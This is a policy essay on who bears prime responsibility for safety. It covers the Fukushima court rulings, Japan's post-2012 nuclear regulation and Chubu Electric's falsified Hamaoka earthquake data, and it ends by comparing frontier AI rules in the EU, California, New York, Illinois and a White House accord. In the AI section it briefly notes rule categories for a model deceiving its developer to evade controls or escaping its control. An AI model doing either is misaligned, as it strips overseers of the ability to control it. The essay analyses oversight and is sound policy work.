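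The court held that directors owed damages only if the tsunami had been foreseeable enough to create a legal duty to act. To decide this, it weighed the harm from an accident against the importance of the electricity supply. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants had generated the equivalent of about 23 per cent of demand in its area in 2008, and the government was promoting nuclear power as national policy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that it was not a sufficient basis for swift construction work.

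The High Court also read some of the evidence differently. The slides for the February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's top management raised the expected tsunami height to at least 7.7 metres. Kazuhiko Yamashita, who presented them, later told prosecutors that those present had approved the plan to strengthen the plant's protection. The court accepted that he had explained the slides but not that anyone had approved the plan. The minutes recorded no discussion of tsunamis, and Yamashita was a suspect when he spoke to prosecutors, with a possible motive to spread the blame. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, still treats the approval as a fact.

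The court's account of a meeting in June 2008 shows that the engineers, too, were arguing from what the regulator would accept, which complicates the picture of prudent engineers and careless managers. Makoto Takao told Muto that the forecasters had given no clear grounds for their view, but that science could not rule it out. His main argument was that NISA's reviewers would not pass a back-check that ignored the forecast. Muto could therefore take this as a problem of getting approval rather than of safety.

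The High Court also objected to comparing the frequency of a tsunami with official goals for reactor damage. A full risk assessment has two further stages, which estimate whether the water would disable equipment and whether that would damage the core, so the estimated frequency of core damage must be lower than the frequency of the tsunami. This is generally correct, but if Okuyama is right that water above 10 metres was almost certain to destroy the cores, the further stages would have lowered the figure very little.

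One of the plaintiffs, Ms Kimura, said on the day of the ruling that she was determined to take the case to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025). The former directors owe TEPCO nothing unless the Supreme Court restores the award.

### Why the acquittals do not refute the inquiries

The Diet commission and the criminal judges could reach different conclusions about the same conduct without either being wrong. An inquiry can study a whole organisation and report what it thinks most likely, while a criminal court must be sure, beyond reasonable doubt, about what each accused person could have known.

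The criminal judges and the inquiries also meant different things by foreseeing the tsunami. The judges asked whether the warning was strong enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant, while the inquiries asked whether TEPCO knew enough to prepare. A risk too small to justify closing a power station can still justify cheap precautions. Such precautions hardly featured in the criminal case because the lawyers had not tried to prove that they would have been ready in time and would have worked.

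The duty was also different. A criminal conviction punishes a person for neglecting a specific obligation, but a company can fail in its prime responsibility through the combined choices of many people, none of whom committed a crime.

The June 2025 ruling is harder to set aside in this way. The shareholders did not have to meet the criminal standard of proof, and they had argued for measures short of a shutdown. The High Court still found that the forecast did not oblige the directors to act. That weakens the claim that the danger was so plain that only a reckless manager could have waited. It counts less against the inquiries, because the judges were deciding whether individuals should owe vast damages. According to a protest statement by the political party Greens Japan (2025), the judges also wrote that the former managers should bear "great social responsibility".

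### Do the rulings teach companies that compliance protects them?

Suzuki compares Japanese nuclear regulation to homework: the regulator sets the tasks, and an operator that completes them counts as safe. In his reading of the criminal verdict, the court decided that TEPCO had no legal obligation to prepare for the tsunami, so it had not forgotten its homework and had done nothing illegal.

This goes further than the judges did. They decided the case on whether the executives could foresee the tsunami, and did not hold that obeying the rules is a defence. An executive with firm evidence of a danger that the rules did not cover could still be guilty.

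The 2022 ruling on the state gives more support to Suzuki's worry. The majority inferred what an order would have achieved from what operators normally did. Courts often reason this way about ordinary businesses. This protects people from being judged in hindsight, but it works badly when a few companies set the normal practice. If they all neglect a precaution, each can defend itself by saying the others did the same. Miura saw this danger and wrote that poor understanding resulting from inaction and negligence should not be a reason to deny that a measure was necessary.

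Compliance did not protect TEPCO, which counts against Suzuki's lesson. By September 2021 the company had agreed to pay victims about 7.1 trillion yen under the Compensation Act, and it could not have reduced that liability with any argument about the JSCE method. It also lost its independence to the state. A board that studied these consequences would not conclude that meeting the standard had been enough. However, state support softens the consequences by keeping the company in business, and the managers who made the decisions have not had to pay for those decisions.

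Heavier personal liability might not improve directors' decisions. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. No director can pay 13 trillion yen, so beyond a certain point a larger award adds little deterrence. Heavier liability could also make managers reluctant to commission a study like the one in 2008, because the result would become the main evidence against them.

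The rulings may encourage companies to keep warnings provisional, which is worse than merely complying with regulations. The executives' defence was strong because the forecast remained contested. A company could therefore conclude that it is safest to send a warning out for more research, describe it as a trial calculation and tell the regulator later. TEPCO did all of this after July 2008, although nobody has shown that it was thinking of lawsuits. Kusano's duty to report would remove much of the advantage of doing this, since it would apply while the science was still in dispute. But he proposed the duty in a separate opinion, and no court has yet convicted anyone for breaching it.

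## Whether stricter regulation after 2012 changed operators' habits

Japan had already replaced the system that the courts were judging. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) took over from NISA and the NSC, and a revised law closed most of the gaps that had let TEPCO wait. It is harder to tell whether operators now do more to find hazards themselves. The most detailed attempt at an answer is the chapter on regulation by Akihide Kugo of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, in Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. The review, which also contains Okuyama's and Suzuki's chapters, describes the rules as they stood in 2020.

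### Binding rules and a stronger regulator

The NSC had been an advisory council that could not punish an operator for breaking the law. The NRA writes binding rules, issues licences and can order a plant to stop. It belongs to the environment ministry instead of METI, but no minister directs its work. Its chairman serves a fixed five-year term with strong protection against dismissal. Staff who join from other ministries cannot go back to them. The Diet commission had asked for much of this.

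The revised law also made severe accident measures compulsory, ending the voluntary arrangements of the 1990s. Under the 2013 standards, operators must keep mobile pumps and power-supply trucks ready, with connection points spread around the plant. They must also build a permanent facility from which staff could control a reactor after a deliberate aircraft crash. Each plant needs several different kinds of power source and cooling system, so that one event cannot disable them all, as the flood did at Fukushima Daiichi.

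The law replaced the back-check with a "backfit" system, which requires reactors that already have permits to meet the latest standards. If a reactor falls short, the NRA can order the operator to modify it or shut it down, and can cancel the licence of an operator that disobeys. In one case, research commissioned by the NRA showed that a past eruption of Daisen, a volcano in western Japan, had been larger than reviewers had assumed. The NRA made Kansai Electric apply again for three plants that had already passed their reviews. Toyoshi Fuketa, then the NRA's chairman, said the finding did not call for an immediate shutdown but that this was no reason to ignore it.

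NISA had done far less in 2002, when it let TEPCO leave the new earthquake forecast to research on probabilities. Enforcement has clearly improved, but the Daisen case is weak evidence that the operators have changed, because the regulator's own research exposed the problem.

The Diet commission had complained that the law did not make the operator's primary responsibility clear. The revised law requires operators to keep improving safety. Within six months of each periodic inspection, an operator must evaluate its plant against the latest knowledge, estimate the risks and test the safety margins. It then reports the results to the NRA and publishes them. The intention is sensible, although the NRA describes this legally required work as voluntary activity within the regulatory framework. The NRA has also warned operators that meeting its standards does not guarantee absolute safety.

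Japan tried something similar about 30 years ago, when operators began periodic safety reviews to bring new knowledge into old plants. According to Kugo, once government inspectors started checking the reviews, operators concentrated on results an inspector could verify, and the reviews became a repetitive routine.

### Regulation as homework

Suzuki compares regulation to homework, with the regulator and operators both treating a pass as safety. The comparison came from Tsuyoshi Shiina, a lawyer who worked in the Diet commission's secretariat. Suzuki's main worry is that this works only if the regulator has thought of every hazard. If it has missed one, nobody else is looking for it, and the public may believe a new safety myth based on "the world's most stringent" rules.

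He supports this with two remarks he attributes to operators' executives. One is that measures agreed in public discussions with the NRA may prove ineffective or irrational in practice. The other, which is close to a definition of a safety ceiling, is that the requirements improve safety to some extent, but once a company has met them, neither the industry nor the NRA sees a need for further effort.

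The evidence behind these remarks is very thin. Suzuki's footnote cites a single interview, with a TEPCO executive on 27 November 2019, and Kugo's industry quotations come from the same interview. The list of interviewees published by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident includes former regulators, politicians and academics, but no executive from any other utility. The admission deserves some weight because it reflects badly on the industry. But it comes from an anonymous executive at the company with the most reason to resent the new regime, and it puts part of the blame on the regulator.

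The executive also complained about examiners who wanted fire engines and power-supply trucks chained down so that they would not topple in an earthquake. Kugo points out that staff could lose time removing the chains in an emergency. The rule reduces the risk that a truck topples and can't be used, but adds to the risk of delay.

Kugo suggests that operators might deliberately stop at the standard because extra equipment can bring further reviews and inspections. He gives no example of a measure that an operator dropped for this reason, but the incentive is plausible and would be perverse. Before 2011, TEPCO feared that going beyond the rules would alarm local residents and help its opponents in court. An operator today might also fear that doing so would reopen its licence review.

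The safety evaluations that operators have published since restarting their reactors provide firmer evidence. At least one covered equipment failures, earthquakes and tsunamis, but left out flooding and fires inside the plant, an earthquake followed by a tsunami, and accidents at several reactors at once. The operator said it would add these as the methods matured. The NRA's guide allowed this delay, even though several of the omitted events had happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Before 2011, TEPCO also gave immature risk assessment methods as a reason to wait, and the government's investigation committee specifically warned against accepting that excuse again.

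Fuketa has made a similar complaint from the regulator's side, saying that operators had not even proposed changes to the limits on how long a plant may run with equipment out of order. They could have used risk calculations to argue for more flexible limits, which would have saved them money. Their silence suggests that they had lost the habit of making their own technical case, although it may also mean that they expected the NRA to refuse.

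### The NRA's case for being strict

In a 2015 lecture that Kugo quotes, Fuketa argued that people had recognised earthquakes and tsunamis as threats before the accident, but that uncertainty about their size and likelihood had encouraged wishful thinking and weakened the will to prepare. That fairly describes TEPCO's decision in July 2008. If companies tend to treat uncertainty as a reason to wait, a regulator has good reason not to let them decide how much uncertainty justifies waiting.

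Eiji Hiraoka, a former senior official at NISA, told the review that the utilities still seemed to think a regulator would give way if they lobbied it enough. He thought the NRA feared that concessions would lead to another delay like the one in the back-check.

The NRA also wanted to deal with operators in public. Shunichi Tanaka, its first chairman, thought private talks would make people suspicious. He was confident that operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" in front of an audience and that the public would notice if discussions became a formality.

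Suzuki objects that an operator can hardly ask for a cheaper or more efficient rule in an open meeting when the public distrusts the whole industry, so it will accept the regulator's demand and keep its doubts to itself. George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the review that the NRA had isolated itself to prove its independence, and that its expensive demands were "really killing the industry". Suzuki also cites press reports that NRA members had settled their policy on volcanic ash in a private meeting with its officials before the public session. If the reports are true, they undermine the NRA's claim to be fully open.

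But "isolated" is too strong, because the NRA's members had held regular discussions with the chief executives of nuclear operators since October 2014, according to the minutes of a special NRA meeting in April 2021. Kingo Hayashi, president of Chubu Electric, had come to that meeting to explain his company's safety work at the Hamaoka plant, and he thanked the members for agreeing to the company's request to meet.

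### Would goals work better than detailed rules?

Suzuki wants Japan to adopt what Shiina calls "objective-driven" regulation. The regulator would set an objective, such as protecting residents from harm in an accident. The operator would work out how to achieve it, and the regulator would check the plan before granting a licence. Suzuki takes Japan's Financial Services Agency as a model. Under its "dynamic supervision", the agency estimates whether a bank might fall below the minimum standards and discusses the problem with the bank before that happens.

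This fits the principle of prime responsibility well, since it makes the operator think about hazards instead of waiting for a list of them. It would also suit a country whose plants face very different coasts and faults. But Suzuki's two main arguments, American practice and the weakness of detailed rules, don't show that it would work in Japan.

Shiina's example of objective-driven regulation is Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the American nuclear rules. Many of these are quite prescriptive. Under one fire protection rule, for instance, one way to separate duplicate sets of safety cables is to keep them more than 20 feet apart. The basic American test is also closer to homework than Suzuki implies. Apostolakis told the review that "adequate protection" is not defined in law, but that regulators assume a plant has achieved it once it complies with the regulations.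 Anything more is a voluntary safety enhancement. To require an enhancement at an existing plant, the American regulator has to show that the benefit outweighs the cost.

The more useful American lesson is in inspection, where inspectors use risk estimates to decide what matters most and look at the results of an operator's safety work as well as its paperwork. The NRA introduced a system modelled on the American one in fiscal 2020, partly to encourage operators to do more than the rules require. Kugo notes that even in the United States, regulators and operators took several years to get used to the system.

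Japan also has its own discouraging experience of goals without detailed rules. Before 2011, operators had wide discretion over severe accidents and used it badly. The 2006 guideline and the ministerial order that Justice Miura relied on set only broad aims for tsunamis, and TEPCO fell back on the JSCE method.

A supporter of goal-setting could reply that those goals were too vague and that nobody enforced them. I think this is right about the past, but it makes the proposal more demanding, because the goal would have to be measurable and the regulator would need the expertise to challenge the operator's plan for meeting it.

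Since 2013, the NRA's goal has been for accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, about a hundredth of the release at Fukushima Daiichi, to happen less than once in a million reactor-years. If 30 reactors ran for 40 years and just met this goal, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 0.12 per cent. But the NRA does not use the goal to decide whether a reactor passes, because it considers estimates for natural hazards too uncertain. That is understandable, but it leaves operators without an official answer to Kondo's old question of when they have done enough.

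Even a precise goal depends on the hazard estimate that goes into the calculation, and the operator usually produces that estimate.

### Peers, regulators and the public

In *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), the IAEA's advisers proposed that several kinds of institution should check the operator. They applied the engineering idea of defence in depth to institutions and called the result "institutional strength in depth".

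The IAEA's *Institutional Strength in Depth in the Nuclear Industry to Sustain Operational Excellence*, a 2023 guide for managers, describes three parts of the system: the industry, its regulators, and outsiders with an interest in safety. All three have to work properly and communicate with one another. The operator keeps primary responsibility, so the others are there to catch its mistakes without taking over its job.

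Kugo explains how oversight is supposed to work in Japan. The operator first checks itself. TEPCO, for example, has an internal safety oversight office. Other Japanese operators then review its work through the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, foreign operators do so through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and the IAEA sends teams. The NRA supervises the operators and has foreign regulators review its performance. Local governments, residents and the media watch both the operators and the NRA.

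In November 2026, an IAEA team finished one such review, checking how Kansai Electric had responded to the recommendations of a 2024 mission to its Mihama plant (World Nuclear News, *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3*, 2026). The review covered the safety of running an old reactor for longer, so it provides little evidence about how the company estimates earthquakes or tsunamis.

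Kugo doubts that Japanese companies will criticise each other frankly. The American industry brought in former naval officers to run its peer reviews, whereas most staff of the Japanese institute come from the companies they review. He doesn't discuss a further problem, which is that most of these reviewers depend on data from the operator. Layers of protection help only if the same failure can't defeat them all. A single flood, for example, can disable every generator in a basement. If the operator's data are false, adding another reviewer may help little.

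### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's conduct since the accident gives mixed evidence. Okuyama judged in the ten-year review that the company's reform was "still only midway". In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. TEPCO had also failed to provide adequate substitutes for faulty intruder-detection equipment. In April 2021 the NRA banned the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible, and did not lift the ban until December 2023.

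In these cases TEPCO fell below the minimum, so they offer little evidence that it treated the minimum as a ceiling. They do show that the regulator had become stricter. NISA let the back-check go unfinished for years, while the NRA kept TEPCO's most valuable plant idle for more than two and a half years over security failures that had not caused an accident.

The Sun Malaysia reported in January 2026 that the plant was due to restart that month, subject to final approval, and TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January. The restart shows that TEPCO satisfied the NRA, but not what the company would do if its engineers again calculated a hazard well above the approved one. The best evidence on that is the flood sealing TEPCO did at the same plant in 2011 and early 2012, before the NRA existed. TEPCO did this work voluntarily, but it had just seen three reactors melt down, so the risk was already obvious.

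### The manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka

The most important evidence comes from Chubu Electric. The Tokyo District Court had cited the flood doors at the company's Hamaoka plant as an example of what operators could do. The plant lies where seismologists expect a huge earthquake, and it has been idle since the government asked the company to shut it in 2011. Chubu Electric applied for the required restart reviews for Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015.

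As a central part of such a review, the NRA examines the operator's calculation of the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. In September 2023 the NRA accepted Chubu Electric's figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity.

The company had told the NRA that it simulated 20 seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees instead picked the wave they wanted first, then chose 19 others that made it look average. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company had a contractor select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

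A simplified calculation shows how much freedom this gave them. Suppose each wave has a single strength, and a wave looks average if nine of the other 19 in its set are weaker. Someone choosing from 1,000 waves could then present the tenth weakest as average, although it is in the bottom 1 per cent. With 30,000 waves, the tenth weakest is in the bottom 0.03 per cent. Real waves also differ in frequency, and these figures show the most that such a method could achieve, not an estimate of what Chubu Electric did.

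The NRA learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025 and began questioning Chubu Electric that May. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the manipulation continued after the questioning began and affected 69 of the 225 sets of data under investigation. The company publicly disclosed the problem in January 2026. In September, a committee of outside lawyers found that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment.

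Hayashi and the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, announced their resignations on 14 September, and the company withdrew its restart applications. The committee did not link either man directly to the manipulation. But it found that top management had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

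This is a worse failure of ownership than treating a minimum as a ceiling. TEPCO's engineers tried to find out how high a wave could be, and their managers set the answer aside. At Chubu Electric, the people who assessed the hazard shaped their estimate to get it through the review. The standard the plant had to meet depended on that estimate, so they were in effect lowering their own minimum. Jiji Press pointed out in *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) that a lower figure can also reduce the cost of earthquake protection and shorten the construction work.

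The pressure on the team fits the homework criticism, since a company that sees a safety review as an exam may be tempted to cheat. But strict rules were probably not the original cause, because the committee concluded that the falsification began by around 2012, before the new standards came into force. One unnamed source told Kyodo that it may have started earlier, after a 2009 earthquake shook Unit 5 beyond some of its design limits (*2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026)). If so, the practice began under NISA.

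The Chubu Electric case counts more heavily against the proposed remedy. Goal-setting regulation would rely even more on the operator's own analysis, which Chubu Electric manipulated. More top-level dialogue with the NRA might not have helped either. When Hayashi met the NRA in April 2021, the falsification had been going on for years, and the NRA did not learn of it for almost four more years.

Tanaka's faith in open meetings also looks too optimistic. Chubu Electric acknowledged in its March 2026 summary report that its analysis had not followed the method it described at the NRA's review meetings. People who watch such meetings can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but they can't see the simulations that a company has left out.

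Whistleblowers inside the company raised concerns about the practice in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A company that took responsibility for its hazard assessment would have wanted to know whether the whistleblowers were right. The internal warnings, the NRA's examiners and the public meetings all failed to stop the practice, but the outside tip eventually did.

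This case involves one company, so it does not show that other operators do the same. Chubu Electric's motives may have been unusually strong because Hamaoka is its only nuclear plant. It is also unclear how much the manipulation understated the danger. Chubu Electric said in March that it could not confirm the effect on the waves it had selected.

Chubu Electric submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November 2026 and disciplined seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, and will have a former head of its nuclear civil engineering department return half of two years' salary. Hayashi was not punished because the company found that he was not directly involved (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). Direct involvement may be a fair test for him as an individual, but it is a narrow one for the head of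 a nuclear operator. His management pressed the team for a quick approval and was also responsible for making sure the earthquake figures were honestly produced.

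## Who must find and control the risks of frontier AI under the rules of 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, assess their own hazards, as Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka. Most of the new rules rely on developers even more than Japan's nuclear rules rely on operators, because the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, writes that decision into a safety framework and is accountable for following it.

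The five most important sets of rules are the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. The table compares them on four questions. It groups the state laws because those of New York and Illinois largely follow California's.

| | Who looks for hazards? | Who sets the acceptable level? | Who checks? | What if the findings are worse than expected? |
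|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developer | Developer, which must justify its criteria | The EU's AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | Reduce the risk; under the code, go ahead only if it is acceptable |
| State laws | Developer | Developer | Developer and state; in Illinois, also outside auditors from 2028 | Follow its own framework and disclose a summary |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Fix the problem |

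### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to the nuclear principle of prime responsibility. Since 2 August 2025, its Article 55 has applied to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU market. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay.

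Under this duty, a developer that discovers a danger must deal with it even if no specific rule covers it, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes any reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely. But Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain afterwards.

A code of practice adds detail to the Act's requirements. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which they finished in July 2025 after nine months. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they described the code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that does not use it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "a minimum standard of practice".

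The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for each company to write a framework that sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must leave a safety margin. The law firm BCLP notes that companies must review the risks at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that the framework is inadequate. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

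Of these regimes, the code is the clearest about what a company must do when it finds a problem. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The weakness is that the same company sets the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the judgement. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but the company does not need a licence from it, whereas a nuclear operator needs one from the NRA.

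Samwald and colleagues also state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The open-ended duty in Article 55 therefore still ranks above the code. But following the code is easier for a company than defending its own method, so many people at these companies may come to think of the code as the whole duty.

### California

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest a replacement. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill, because it relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

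California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These thresholds are fixed and fairly easy to check, but they only determine which companies the law covers and don't set how safe a model has to be.

The state defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

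Developers are responsible for finding out whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the safeguards it then applies, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The state does not set or approve the thresholds.

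The law requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment, one of the ten subjects, but does not require them to have an assessment done. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 is weakest when a developer finds more risk than it expected. The law does not forbid the release of a model, however dangerous the tests suggest it is. The developer must follow its own framework and, when it releases the model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

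Faster reporting applies only to "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An alarming test result does not count by itself, so a finding comparable to TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation would reach the state through the slower summaries.

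Legislators seem to have known that the law asks for less than safety requires. They declared in the law's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This resembles prime responsibility, but a finding only explains why legislators acted and creates no obligation.

One of SB 53's closing provisions has more legal effect. Under it, complying with the act does not relieve a company of duties under other laws. The IAEA's requirement for nuclear operators goes further, because it preserves the operator's responsibility for safety itself. California's provision helps only where another law already imposes a duty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI that relies on one such law, which covers unauthorised access to computers.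 But lawsuits like this usually come after the damage.

California's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the 500-million-dollar threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

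SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share their reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These requirements would have helped at a company where warnings never reached the top. At Chubu Electric, senior managers heard the warnings and dismissed them, so the right to go to the attorney general is more valuable than an internal channel.

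### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the version signed in December 2025 barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. If a developer had found such a risk in its own model, releasing the model could have been illegal.

That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with legislators and signed them on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators repealed the original article and replaced much of it with California's text, which contains no such ban. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about due care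 almost word for word.

New York kept some provisions of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original amounts, to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones.

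Illinois has done the most to bring in outside scrutiny. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles California's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the same law firm, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

### The White House accord

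The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, but it calls for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these layers.

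First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator does its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

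This structure is sensible, and the board committee addresses a weakness the Diet commission found at TEPCO, whose central risk meetings never considered a severe accident. But all four layers are inside the company or hired by it. The accord does not set an acceptable level of risk, and its published terms require a company that finds a serious problem to fix it, but not to tell the government.

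In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement in which SpaceX appears in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

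The "minimum internal standards" are each company's own, whereas in nuclear regulation a minimum normally comes from outside the company, even when, as in Japan, the industry helped to shape it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. They accepted that legislators might eventually turn these into law, which would then be based on standards the industry had drafted.

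Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A more favorable reading is that outside auditors will start work at all six companies at least a year before any state law requires them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start rather than the only thing the companies would ever do.

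The value of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she has a financial interest in the answer. But the question is a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

Other recent agreements are even more general. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had signed ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles. A month earlier, governments had rightly declared in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. The declaration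 refers to "common responsibility" but does not specify who is accountable first.

### Government tests

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, it ruled out certifying the models that developers submit for testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator and would not aim to designate any system as safe, because it was unclear that existing techniques could justify such a judgement. When the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024, they called the findings preliminary and cited their limited time and resources.

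The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. The vetting covers national security risks and is voluntary for developers, Newsday (2026) reported.

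None of these tests relieves a developer of responsibility, since neither government offers to take it over. But they may still protect a company from some public criticism, because people can easily misunderstand the statement that the government tested a model, particularly if the testing lasts a month and ends with a release. On 9 September, advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework behind the vetting, which the administration had kept confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They objected to a confidential process on principle. Confidentiality is also a practical problem, because outsiders who do not know what the government looked for cannot tell how much a clean result is worth.

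### How a framework differs from a fixed limit

Outsiders can check a nuclear plant against its design-basis tsunami height. An inspector could confirm that the pump motors TEPCO raised in 2002 stood above 5.7 metres. That figure was too low, but it was the same for every inspector, and TEPCO could not change the JSCE method behind it on its own.

In a frontier AI framework, a company usually promises to apply a certain safeguard if a model has a certain dangerous capability. The company picks the capability, designs the test, and often decides whether the model has passed, so checking the promise means examining those judgements.

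There are good reasons for leaving these decisions to developers. No accepted method exists for calculating how capable a model can safely be, and a limit that legislators fixed in 2025 might already be useless. Like a nuclear operator, the developer has the best knowledge and can act fastest, and it can promise more than legislators would dare to require. Because the state laws make developers publish their frameworks, outsiders can also compare them and embarrass the company with the weakest.

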